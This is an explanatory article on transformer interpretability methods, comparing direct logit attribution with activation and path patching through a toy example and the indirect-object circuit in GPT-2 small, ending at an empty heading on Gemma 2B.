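# Residual stream attribution and activation patching: checking a proposed circuit with and without interventions

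## How an output splits into contributions, and what patching measures instead

Residual stream attribution and activation patching are two methods for finding which parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, produce a particular output. Attribution divides the output score from one ordinary run of the model among the parts that added to it. Patching alters a part and measures how much the score changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside trained networks, use both as evidence for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour. The two methods often give different numbers for the same component of the same model, sometimes with opposite signs. Much of this disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements, because the methods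 measure different quantities.

### The residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

The model carries one vector per position, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the token's learned embedding, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, where it stays for later components unless one of them cancels it.

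Attention heads and MLP layers both add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to average vectors derived from those positions' streams, multiplies the average by its own output matrix and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, passing the stream through a bank of neurons with a nonlinear activation. Elhage and colleagues point out that running a layer's heads separately and adding up their outputs gives exactly the same answer as the usual textbook method, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. The two are equal because that matrix can be cut into one slice per head. So every head has its own term in the sum, and by the same reasoning every MLP neuron has one too.

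After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream, plus a bias in some models.

### From a sum of vectors to a sum of scores

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" as an example throughout. The quantity to explain is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

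Write x for the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Since components only ever add to the stream,

x = e + a₁ + a₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

where e is the embedding, the a's are the outputs of the attention heads and the m's are the outputs of the MLP layers. (Fixed bias vectors appear in the sum as well, and cause no difficulty.)

Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of x's entries from each entry, divides by the entries' standard deviation s, multiplies each entry by a learned gain g and adds a learned bias β. The vector u is the unembedding vector of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The logit difference is the dot product of u with the normalised stream, plus the difference of the two tokens' unembedding biases.

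Two of the normalisation steps can move out of the way. Multiplying the entries of x by g and then taking the dot product with u gives the same number as multiplying the entries of u by g and leaving x alone, so the gain folds into the direction. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation: the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It therefore makes no difference whether one centres the whole stream, each component separately, or the direction itself. Call the direction after both changes w, the answer direction. Then

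logit difference = (w · x) / s + b

with b collecting the constants. Substituting the sum for x gives

logit difference = (w · e) / s + (w · a₁) / s + (w · a₂) / s + … + (w · m₁) / s + … + b

Each term is the attributed contribution of one component, and the procedure is direct logit attribution. The bias b belongs to no component. Many recent models use a simpler normalisation, RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries; the derivation is the same with one step fewer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, state it in that form and check it against the running model. Their components add up to the model's own score with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. (A nat is the natural unit for logits. A difference of one nat makes one token about 2.7 times as probable as the other.)

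The division by s needs defending because the standard deviation depends on every component of x and is not linear. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to treat s as a constant with the value it took in the run. The contributions still add up exactly with this frozen scale, because s is a fixed number once the run is over.

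It is a mistake to read (w · a) / s as the amount the output would lose without a. Suppose that the stream consists of two identical vectors from two components and that b is zero. Attribution gives each component half of the logit difference, but deleting one component halves both the stream and the divisor, so the logit difference does not change. *READ* (2026), which attributes the decisions of a video classifier, makes the general point that a normalised readout depends on the direction of the stream and not on its length, so attribution wrongly gives credit to a contribution that only lengthens the stream. In that classifier, the part of the readout direction to which the score is insensitive made up 32 to 44 per cent of the whole. Comparing GPT-2 with and without layer normalisation is one way to measure how much this matters in a language model.

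### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution grew out of the logit lens, an older and cruder technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens stops the model after some layer, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at that point, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes direct logit attribution as an extension of the lens from the accumulated stream to single components.

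*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (TransformerLens, 2026), a code listing from a widely used interpretability library, applies the logit lens and attribution to a very small model given "Why did the chicken cross the". The lens tracks how the answer builds up through the layers. The token "road" ranks 4,442nd in the vocabulary before the first layer, rises to 78th before the seventh, drops back to 387th before the eighth and finishes 6th. Attribution measures what each component added, and among the embeddings and attention layers it identifies the fourth attention layer as the largest contributor to "road". For the lens, the code recomputes the normalisation scale from each intermediate stream. For attribution, it divides every component by the single scale stored from the full run, because otherwise the contributions would not add up.

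### Why a difference of logits

A single logit can be decomposed in the same way, but it means little by itself because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A component can therefore have a large score just because it raises every logit equally. Subtracting one logit from another cancels any such shift, and the result equals the difference between the two log-probabilities.

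The subtraction also cancels any effect that is the same for both answers, such as that of a component that raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally because the sentence calls for a city. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference for patching as well, largely because it is close to linear in the stream. Probability is not linear, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda add that probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

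The logit difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. A corrupted run usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Linear in what?

The final residual stream is a linear combination of component outputs, each with weight 1, but removing a component does not necessarily just subtract its term. As John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, each of those outputs is a nonlinear function of the stream before it. If an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream at some middle layer, every later component receives a different input and produces a different output, so the final stream does not shift by v or by any simple function of v.

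Hewitt goes further and argues that the additive form is easy to obtain. Even in a network with no residual connections, the final state is "linear" in the outputs of the layers, with weight 1 on the last layer and 0 on the rest. This is correct, but it seems to prove less than it might, because attribution in such a network would assign the whole score to the last layer, which is true but not useful. Residual connections give a sum with many terms worth examining, but they don't let us predict what happens when one of those terms changes, and Hewitt's note is hard to dispute on that point.

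The error is largest for early components, which have the most layers after them. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) distinguishes two causes. A later attention head may amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and cancellation can give the earlier head's attributed contribution the wrong sign. A head's output may also point along the answer direction only after a later MLP transforms it, in which case a linear projection of that output misses the head's role entirely.

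### Activation patching

Patching deals with these problems by running the model again. In the form that Zhang and Nanda describe, the experimenter does three runs. The first is a clean run on the prompt of interest ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), which the experimenter uses to store the activations. The second is a corrupted run on a similar prompt with a different answer ("The Colosseum is in"). The third repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activation with the one from the clean run, and everything after that component computes as it normally would. If the logit difference moves back towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers often report the result as the patched score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score. A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means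 that it fully restored the clean score.

The experimenter can also put a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, call the clean-into-corrupted direction denoising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether restoring a component is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour survives without that component. In an AND arrangement, component C produces the answer only if both A and B carry the right information. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. Corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the answer, so noising finds all three. In an OR arrangement, C needs only one of A and B. Corrupting A alone changes nothing because B is still enough, but denoising finds all three. Real models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on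 an earlier head behaves like the AND case, and redundant heads behave like the OR case.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can locate components that handle the politician's identity. It will miss components that establish that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Attribution counts those components' contributions in full, provided they favour the right token over the wrong one.

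Ablation is the same operation with a less specific replacement. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another prompt, so it is a form of noising. Zero ablation is the easiest option but the hardest to justify, because a trained model may never produce a zero there and later layers may respond erratically. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score responses, reserves zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of prompts.

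The result of a patching experiment can depend on what replaces the original activations. Gao and Gao tested a proposed circuit by keeping its heads and replacing the output of all other heads at the final position. They first used averages over ordinary text as replacements. On prompts with rare words as labels, the score in favour of the correct label was −0.79 nats with the circuit's heads kept, −0.83 with a random set of the same size and −0.82 with no heads kept, so the test did not distinguish the circuit from either alternative. When the replacements came from matched prompts with the same labels, the circuit clearly outperformed the random set. The method of corrupting the prompt also matters. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, and the peak effect was two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped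 in another landmark. They suspect that the noise pushes the model outside the range of inputs it can handle.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) connects the methods with a two-line derivation. Let a be the output of one head and W the unembedding matrix, ignoring layer normalisation. The head's output reaches the logits both directly and through everything later components compute from it, which Wendler writes as R(a). The logits are therefore W(a + R(a)) = Wa + WR(a). Wendler calls Wa the direct effect and WR(a) the indirect effect.

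The labels are slightly generous. R(a) contains everything that the later layers add, including parts that have nothing to do with this head, so WR(a) is not yet the effect of anything. An effect needs a comparison. Replace a with some other value a′ and the logits change by

W(a − a′) + W(R(a) − R(a′))

Terms that do not depend on the head have now dropped out. The whole change is the total effect, which ordinary activation patching measures. The first part of the change is the direct effect, the change that would occur if every later component kept producing its old output. In a model with layer normalisation, the direct effect also includes the recomputed final scale. The second part is the indirect effect, which passes through later components.

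To measure only the direct effect, an experimenter patches the component while holding the later components at their values from the original run. This is a case of path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen target, here the output.

Direct logit attribution computes (w · a) / s from a single run. This equals the direct effect only if a′ is the zero vector and the scale s does not change. Researchers often ignore this difference, and several works, including *Summing Up the Facts*, describe attribution as measuring a component's direct effect.

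### A worked example

A model with four parts is enough to show how a part's contribution can differ from the effect of patching it. We fix the normalisation scale at 1 and ignore biases, so that contributions add. The parts are an embedding and three heads, A, B and C, ordered from earliest to latest. In the clean run, their contributions to the logit difference are 0.5, 0, 3.0 and −0.5, for a total of 3.0.

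Head A writes at right angles to the answer direction, so its attribution is zero. But head B takes its input from what A writes, and contributes 3.0 when A has its clean value and −1.0 when A has its value from the corrupted prompt. Head C partly counteracts B by contributing 0.25 minus a quarter of B's contribution. The embedding at the last position is the same in both prompts. The table shows each component's attribution in each run and the total effect of putting its corrupted value into the clean run, calculated as the clean output minus the patched output.

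| Component | Attribution, clean run | Attribution, corrupted run | Difference | Total effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Head B | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Head C | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Output | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | |

Patching A changes B to −1.0 and C to 0.5, and the output falls to 0. So A has an attributed contribution of zero but a total effect of 3.0, the entire logit difference, and all of that effect is indirect. Someone who relied on attribution alone would have left A out of the circuit.

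Attribution and patching also give different values for head C, but for a different reason. The scale is fixed, and C has no indirect effect because nothing comes after it. C's attribution is −0.5, but patching it raises the output from 3.0 to 4.0, an effect of −1.0. The values differ because attribution compares C's output with a vector of zeros, whereas patching compares it with what C writes on the other prompt, which is 0.5. The same difference in reference point gives the embedding an attribution of 0.5 but a patching effect of zero.

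Subtracting one run's attributions from the other's fixes this. The difference is −1.0 for C, which equals its patching effect, and 0 for the embedding. If the scale is held fixed, the difference for every component is its direct effect, because both methods now use the same reference.

For B, the difference of attributions still does not match the effect of patching. Patching B alone lowers the output from 3.0 to 0, a total effect of 3.0, while the difference of B's attributions is 4.0. B's own contribution falls by 4.0, but C's rises from −0.5 to 0.5 in response, which offsets 1.0 of that loss. If the experimenter holds C at −0.5, the output falls by the full 4.0, to −1.0. This offsetting is called self-repair and occurs in real models, including Pythia and GPT-2 XL.

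B's attribution in the clean run and its total effect are both 3.0, but only by coincidence. The attribution is 1.0 too low because it uses the wrong reference for this comparison, and compensation by C lowers the total effect by the same amount. The two methods no longer agree when B is replaced with other values. Zero ablation of B leaves C at 0.25 and the output at 0.75, so the effect is 2.25. Replacing B with its average over the two prompts, 1.0, leaves the output at 1.5, so the effect is 1.5. All three effects are correct, and they differ because each comes from replacing B with a different value.

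The last column does not add up to the output, and need not. A and B each have a total effect of 3.0 because they lie on the same path, and patching counts that path once for each of them. Attributions always add up to the output, but this follows from the arithmetic and is true whether or not anyone understands the model. Gao and Gao call their own decomposition an "accounting identity" and say that it does not test whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

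### The same pattern in a real model

Gao and Gao applied both methods to one circuit, and their figures resemble the toy example on a larger scale. Their prompts list short sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", and the model must label a new sentence by working out which class each label stands for. In Qwen3-4B they identify "reader" heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, that collect the matching labels, and "copier" heads in layers 30 to 35 that turn the collected information into logits.

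On intact prompts with twelve examples, the correct label leads by 0.68 nats. Attribution assigns 0.66 nats of this lead to attention in layers 30 to 35, 0.14 to attention in layers 21 to 29, where the readers are, and −0.11 to the late MLPs. By this measure, the readers contribute little. Gao and Gao then subtracted attributions between paired prompts that differ only in class. The score changes by −1.33 nats, with −1.12 from the late attention layers, −0.36 from attention in layers 21 to 29, and +0.25 from the late MLPs. The readers' layers therefore account for about a quarter of the change.

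Patching gives the reader heads more than twice the share that attribution does. On prompts with six examples and rare words as labels, changing the class moved the score by −1.80 nats. Copying in the outputs of twenty reader heads from the changed prompt moved it by −1.08, or 60 per cent of that change. Gao and Gao then held the inputs of the attention heads in layers 30 to 35 at their original values, and the effect shrank to −0.81. When they also held the inputs of the MLPs in those layers fixed, it shrank to −0.39. This remainder is roughly the readers' direct effect. It is 22 per cent of the full change, close to the quarter suggested by subtracting attributions. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ and the twenty heads are only part of the nine layers. Still, the gap between the two methods mostly closes once both use the same reference and later components stay fixed.

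In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the same pinning removed none of the readers' effect, so in that model the readers affect the logits directly rather than through later layers. Attribution from a single run would not have shown which of the two arrangements a model has.

### Attribution patching, and what each method costs

A third technique, attribution patching, approximates activation patching and, despite its name, has little to do with splitting up the residual stream. It multiplies the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a component's activation, computed in the corrupted run, by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. The result estimates the effect of a patch by treating the model as linear near the corrupted run.

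Attribution patching uses a gradient that runs back through all the later layers, so its estimate includes indirect effects. In the toy example, each unit that B adds raises the output by only 0.75, because C subtracts 0.25 in response. Attribution patching multiplies B's change of 4.0 by 0.75 and gets the total effect, 3.0, whereas subtracting attributions gives 4.0. The estimate is exact here only because C responds linearly to B. It can be very inaccurate when a patch changes a large part of the stream or moves an attention pattern from nearly off to nearly on.

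The reason to tolerate this is speed. Direct logit attribution gets every component's contribution from one forward pass, or from two when comparing a pair of prompts. Attribution patching covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every patch. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so patching each head once takes 1,152 runs per pair of prompts, and patching each head separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 115,200. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, then moving to smaller components, and leaving path patching until there are particular connections to test.

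## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small: what attribution confirms and what it cannot see

The best-known test case for both methods is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the circuit mainly by patching. Their account implies which heads should have a large attributed contribution and which should have almost none, so attribution can be compared with it head by head.

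### The task and the proposed circuit

The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

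A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does roughly this, using 26 heads in seven classes. They label each head by layer and number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

The early heads detect which name is repeated. Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10) attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal at the second about the first one's position. Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9, with 5.8 and 5.9 as weaker cases) supply the same information but depend on two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11). The previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, and the induction heads use this to attend from the second "John" to that word.

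Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where S stands for "subject") then carry the signal to the last position, the word "to", where the model predicts the next word. There the signal enters the queries of the name movers. A query is a vector that a head computes at the position it writes to and compares with the earlier positions to set its attention weights. The signal changes the name movers' queries so that these heads attend less to "John".

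The three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the stream at the last position. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend to the same name but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) do little until an experimenter ablates the three regular name movers.

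If this account is right, the name movers should have large positive attributed contributions at the last position and the negative name movers large negative ones. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads should score near zero because they write at other positions. A vector written at the second "John" is not a term in the sum at "to", and only a later head can move its content there. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position, so their outputs are in the sum. The circuit requires those outputs to change a query, which they can do without pointing along the answer direction, but they may overlap with it somewhat. Their contributions should therefore be small, though not necessarily zero.

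### The measured contributions

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* applies both methods to the same eight prompts, which are four sentences in two versions each, one with each name as the answer. The prompts are paired because the model favours some names regardless of the sentence. The bias of the final normalisation alone raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary", and averaging over the two versions cancels this. The average logit difference is 3.55, with individual prompts between 1.72 and 5.77.

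Name mover 9.9 makes the largest contribution, 2.99, which is 84 per cent of the total. Name mover 9.6 is the other large positive head, while 10.0 and some of the backup heads have smaller values. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have large negative contributions, as predicted. Head 10.7 contributes about −1.9, which makes the wrong name about seven times as likely relative to the right one. Almost the whole score comes from the attention heads in layer 9, and attention in layers 10 and 11 lowers it on balance.

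One pass over eight prompts recovers four of the five heads that should have large contributions, with the right sign for all four. It does not reveal the S-inhibition, duplicate-token or induction heads. Someone with only these numbers would know which heads write the answer, but not what causes them to write "Mary".

### Patching one head at a time

The corrupted prompts for the patching experiment swap the giver's name, so "John gave the bag to" becomes "Mary gave the bag to" and the correct answer changes from Mary to John. The logit difference on these prompts, still measured as the clean answer's logit minus the other name's, is −3.55.

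A difference in reference point is one reason the two methods usually disagree, but in this design it cannot explain why a head ranks high under one method and low under the other. The corrupted prompts are the same eight prompts in a different order, with the right and wrong names exchanged, so a head that contributes 2.99 on average in the clean runs must contribute −2.99 in the corrupted ones. Subtracting the corrupted attributions from the clean ones doubles every head's number and also doubles the gap to be explained, from 3.55 to 7.10, so each head's share stays the same.

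When TransformerLens copied clean head outputs into the corrupted runs, the heads missing from the attribution results had clear effects. These were S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, duplicate-token head 3.0, and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Patching the whole residual stream one position at a time showed where the information was. In the early layers, restoring the stream at the second name recovered nearly the full score. Around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the important position changed to the last one.

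Zhang and Nanda ran a similar test on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using exchanged names and measuring the logit difference, they detected heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 as helpful and 10.7 and 11.10 as harmful. All seven belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But the test missed name movers 9.6 and 10.0, even though 9.6 is one of the easiest heads to find by attribution. The threshold partly explains this, since a few very large effects raise the standard deviation. Responses from later heads may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues report that the outputs of later negative and backup heads depend on those of earlier name movers.

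Wang and colleagues also measure the effect of every head in the circuit. They ran the circuit alone, replacing the output of each other head with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. They then removed some of the circuit's own heads in the same way and measured how much the score changed when they removed one more. The table lists these changes beside the attributed contributions from the eight prompts.

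| Head | Class | Attributed contribution | Heads already removed | Change on removing this head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.99 | none | −0.36 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | positive, smaller | 9.9 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | large, positive | 9.9, 10.0 | +0.20 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | about −1.9 | 11.10 | +0.94 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | large, negative | 10.7 | +0.80 |
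| 8.10 | S-inhibition | small | other S-inhibition heads | −0.77 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | small | other S-inhibition heads | −0.68 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | small | other S-inhibition heads | −0.62 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | small | other S-inhibition heads | −0.19 |
| 5.5 | Induction | small | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | −1.15 |
| 6.9 | Induction | small | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | small | 0.10, 3.0 | −1.30 |
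| 0.10 | Duplicate-token | small | 0.1, 3.0 | −1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | small | 0.1, 0.10 | −0.45 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | small | 2.2 | −0.97 |
| 2.2 | Previous-token | small | 4.11 | −0.44 |

The two columns rank the heads in almost opposite order. Removing duplicate-token head 0.1 lowers the score more than three times as much as removing 9.9, the head with by far the largest contribution. The comparison is uneven, because Wang and colleagues removed most of the early heads when no others of their class remained, but removed 9.9 while 9.6 and 10.0 were still in place. Even so, the two values for 9.9, 0.36 and 2.99, are far apart. The result for 9.6 is stranger, because removing it after the other two name movers slightly raised the score. Only the negative name movers have large values with consistent signs under both methods.

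Head 4.11 also shows that attribution patching, a linear approximation based on gradients, can miss most of a head's effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) ranks the head 7th by its true patching effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Correcting for the model's curvature raises it to 12th. The same paper calls 4.11 a duplicate-token head, while Wang and colleagues class it as a previous-token head because of where it attends.

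### The direction of the patch

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, re-examined the circuit and found that noising and denoising also rank the heads differently. When the corrupted prompt exchanges the names, the two rankings in GPT-2 small have a correlation of 0.919. When it contains three unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15.

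They attribute the gap to interactions between heads, where the effect of one head depends on the state of the others. Noising understates the backup heads because the regular name movers are still copying the name. Denoising, which starts from the corrupted run, gives the duplicate-token and previous-token heads effects near zero. This makes sense if the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names. Neither "Mary" nor "John" is then there to copy, so restoring the signal about the repeated name can't affect which of them is copied. The exchanged-name prompts of TransformerLens contain both names, and the same kind of patch did identify head 3.0 there.

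A near-zero patching effect is therefore no better reason to leave a head out of a circuit than a near-zero attribution is, unless the experimenter has tried more than one kind of corrupted prompt.

Individually, the MLP layers contribute little to the score by attribution. Patching them one at a time identifies only the first as important, and that layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 small whatever the task. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the logit difference fell to −1.1. They left the role of these layers for later work.

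### Path patching and the direct route

Wang and colleagues devised path patching while tracing this circuit. To measure the direct effect of 9.9, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and stored the activations from both.
2. They ran the original sentence again with the output of 9.9 taken from the version with unrelated names, and held every other head at its original output. MLPs and normalisation recomputed as usual.
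3. They compared the resulting logit difference with the original one, and averaged the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Path patching prevents other heads from responding, so a negative name mover cannot offset the loss of head 9.9, and a backup head cannot take over. This makes it the fairest comparison for attribution, although the two methods still differ in scale and reference point. In this version, the patch can also reach the output through later MLPs. The difference in reference point is probably minor for this task, because a name mover that copies "Alice" writes little that distinguishes "Mary" from "John". Its contribution on the second sentence should therefore average close to zero.

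The results agree with attribution. Patching the direct routes of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the score sharply, while patching those of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Few other heads had much effect. The disappearance of 9.6 from the results of Zhang and Nanda is therefore little evidence of whether it writes the answer, since an intervention that holds other heads fixed does find it.

The same procedure can measure an effect on something other than the output. The experimenter records how the patch changes a chosen input, such as the queries of the name movers, then inserts the changed queries into a new run on the original sentence and recomputes everything after them. Wang and colleagues used this to work backwards from the answer. They found four heads that affected the name movers' queries and called them S-inhibition heads. These heads copy vectors from the second "John", and those vectors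 depended on heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9. The induction heads depended on heads 2.2 and 4.11. Attribution at the last position could have started this search but not continued it, although later methods extend attribution to earlier heads without interventions.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used gradients to score each connection between components, which takes less compute but gives a less complete picture. It grouped the scores by the class of head where the connection starts. Scores for connections from name movers and negative name movers clearly skew in opposite directions, while those from the earlier classes (previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads) centre on zero. The earlier classes could still have a few strong connections, because each head has many connections and the circuit needs only some of them.

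### What the attention patterns add

Head 9.9 favours the right name, with a contribution of 2.99, but the contribution alone doesn't explain how. Attention patterns partly explain this. From the last position, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more they attend to a name, the more their output points in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples.

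Wang and colleagues then tested whether these heads copy names in general. They took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's output matrices as if the head attended only to that position, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. The name was there more than 95 per cent of the time for each name mover, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers reached 98 per cent with the sign reversed. The answer therefore depends on where these heads attend, which the S-inhibition heads control.

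The S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the route from all four heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Another experiment replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences and let the rest of the model recompute. When those sentences reversed both the identity and the position of the repeated name, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The model now favored the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favored the right one, even though the four heads had small attributed contributions.

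Position affected the score more than the name did. Reversing only the position took the score to −0.99, while reversing only the name left it at 1.77. Wang and colleagues fitted the results with a weighted sum, using weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name. The mean error was 7 per cent of the normal score. Patching a changed position into the duplicate-token and induction heads reproduced at least 88 per cent of the drop, which supports the claim that the position signal starts there.

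Attention patterns also distinguish heads that patching does not. In TransformerLens's patching results, heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 all appear to detect repeated names. But 3.0 attends from a name's second occurrence to its first, while the other two attend to the word after the first occurrence, as induction heads do. Wang and colleagues confirmed the difference on repeated sequences of random tokens, where 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in the model.

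Attention patterns can also reveal artefacts of patching. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of another name, duplicate-token head 0.10 appeared to harm performance. On clean prompts, the head helps the model by attending to the first occurrence of the name. The noise had largely removed that attention, so the corruption probably caused the negative effect.

An attention pattern shows only which position a head takes information from, and the residual stream at "John" may by then hold much besides the name. For causal evidence, TransformerLens patched the attention patterns and the values (the vectors that heads copy) separately. Patching the patterns mattered for the early heads and the name movers, while patching the values mattered for the S-inhibition heads. This closely fits the proposed circuit, in which an S-inhibition head attends to the second name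 in both prompts but finds different information there, and a name mover copies in the same way in both prompts but attends to a different name in each.

### Removing the name movers

In TransformerLens, setting head 9.9's output to zero at the last position lowered the score on the eight prompts from 3.55 to 2.92. This loss of 0.63 is about a fifth of the head's attributed contribution. If attributed contributions were causal effects, the score would have fallen to 0.57.

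Attribution on the ablated run shows what offset the rest of the expected drop. Negative name mover 10.7 became less negative, which added about 1 to the score, and backup head 10.10 added about 0.8. Several smaller changes made up most of the remainder. The final normalisation scale also fell by about 4 per cent, which slightly enlarged every contribution but accounted for only about 0.1 of the offset. A single attribution run does not reveal this self-repair, which later work measured more widely in Pythia and GPT-2 XL.

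Wang and colleagues found the effect by ablating all three name movers together. To their surprise, the score fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and looked for heads whose direct effect had grown. They set a threshold of 2 per cent, which they call arbitrary, and labelled the eight heads above it that belonged to no other class as backup name movers. Head 10.7 had switched to promoting the right answer.

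The label "backup name mover" fits only half of these heads well. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 attends more to the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Wang and colleagues suggested that the redundancy came from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

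Redundancy also makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. The 26 heads alone keep 87 per cent of the full model's score. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads comes within 0.1 of the full score, even though it leaves out heads known to affect the answer. A harder test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compare their scores. The scores still matched when the heads were chosen at random or by class, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by as much as 3.09.

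Later tests suggest something similar. *some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. With all MLPs left in place, the circuit kept 50 per cent of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads with values from unrelated-name sentences lowered the score by 3.68, less than patching only the circuit's 26 heads did. The heads outside the circuit evidently affect the score on this task, at least once the circuit is broken.

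The account led to one successful prediction about behaviour. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating the correct name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence was about the subject instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

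### Subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B

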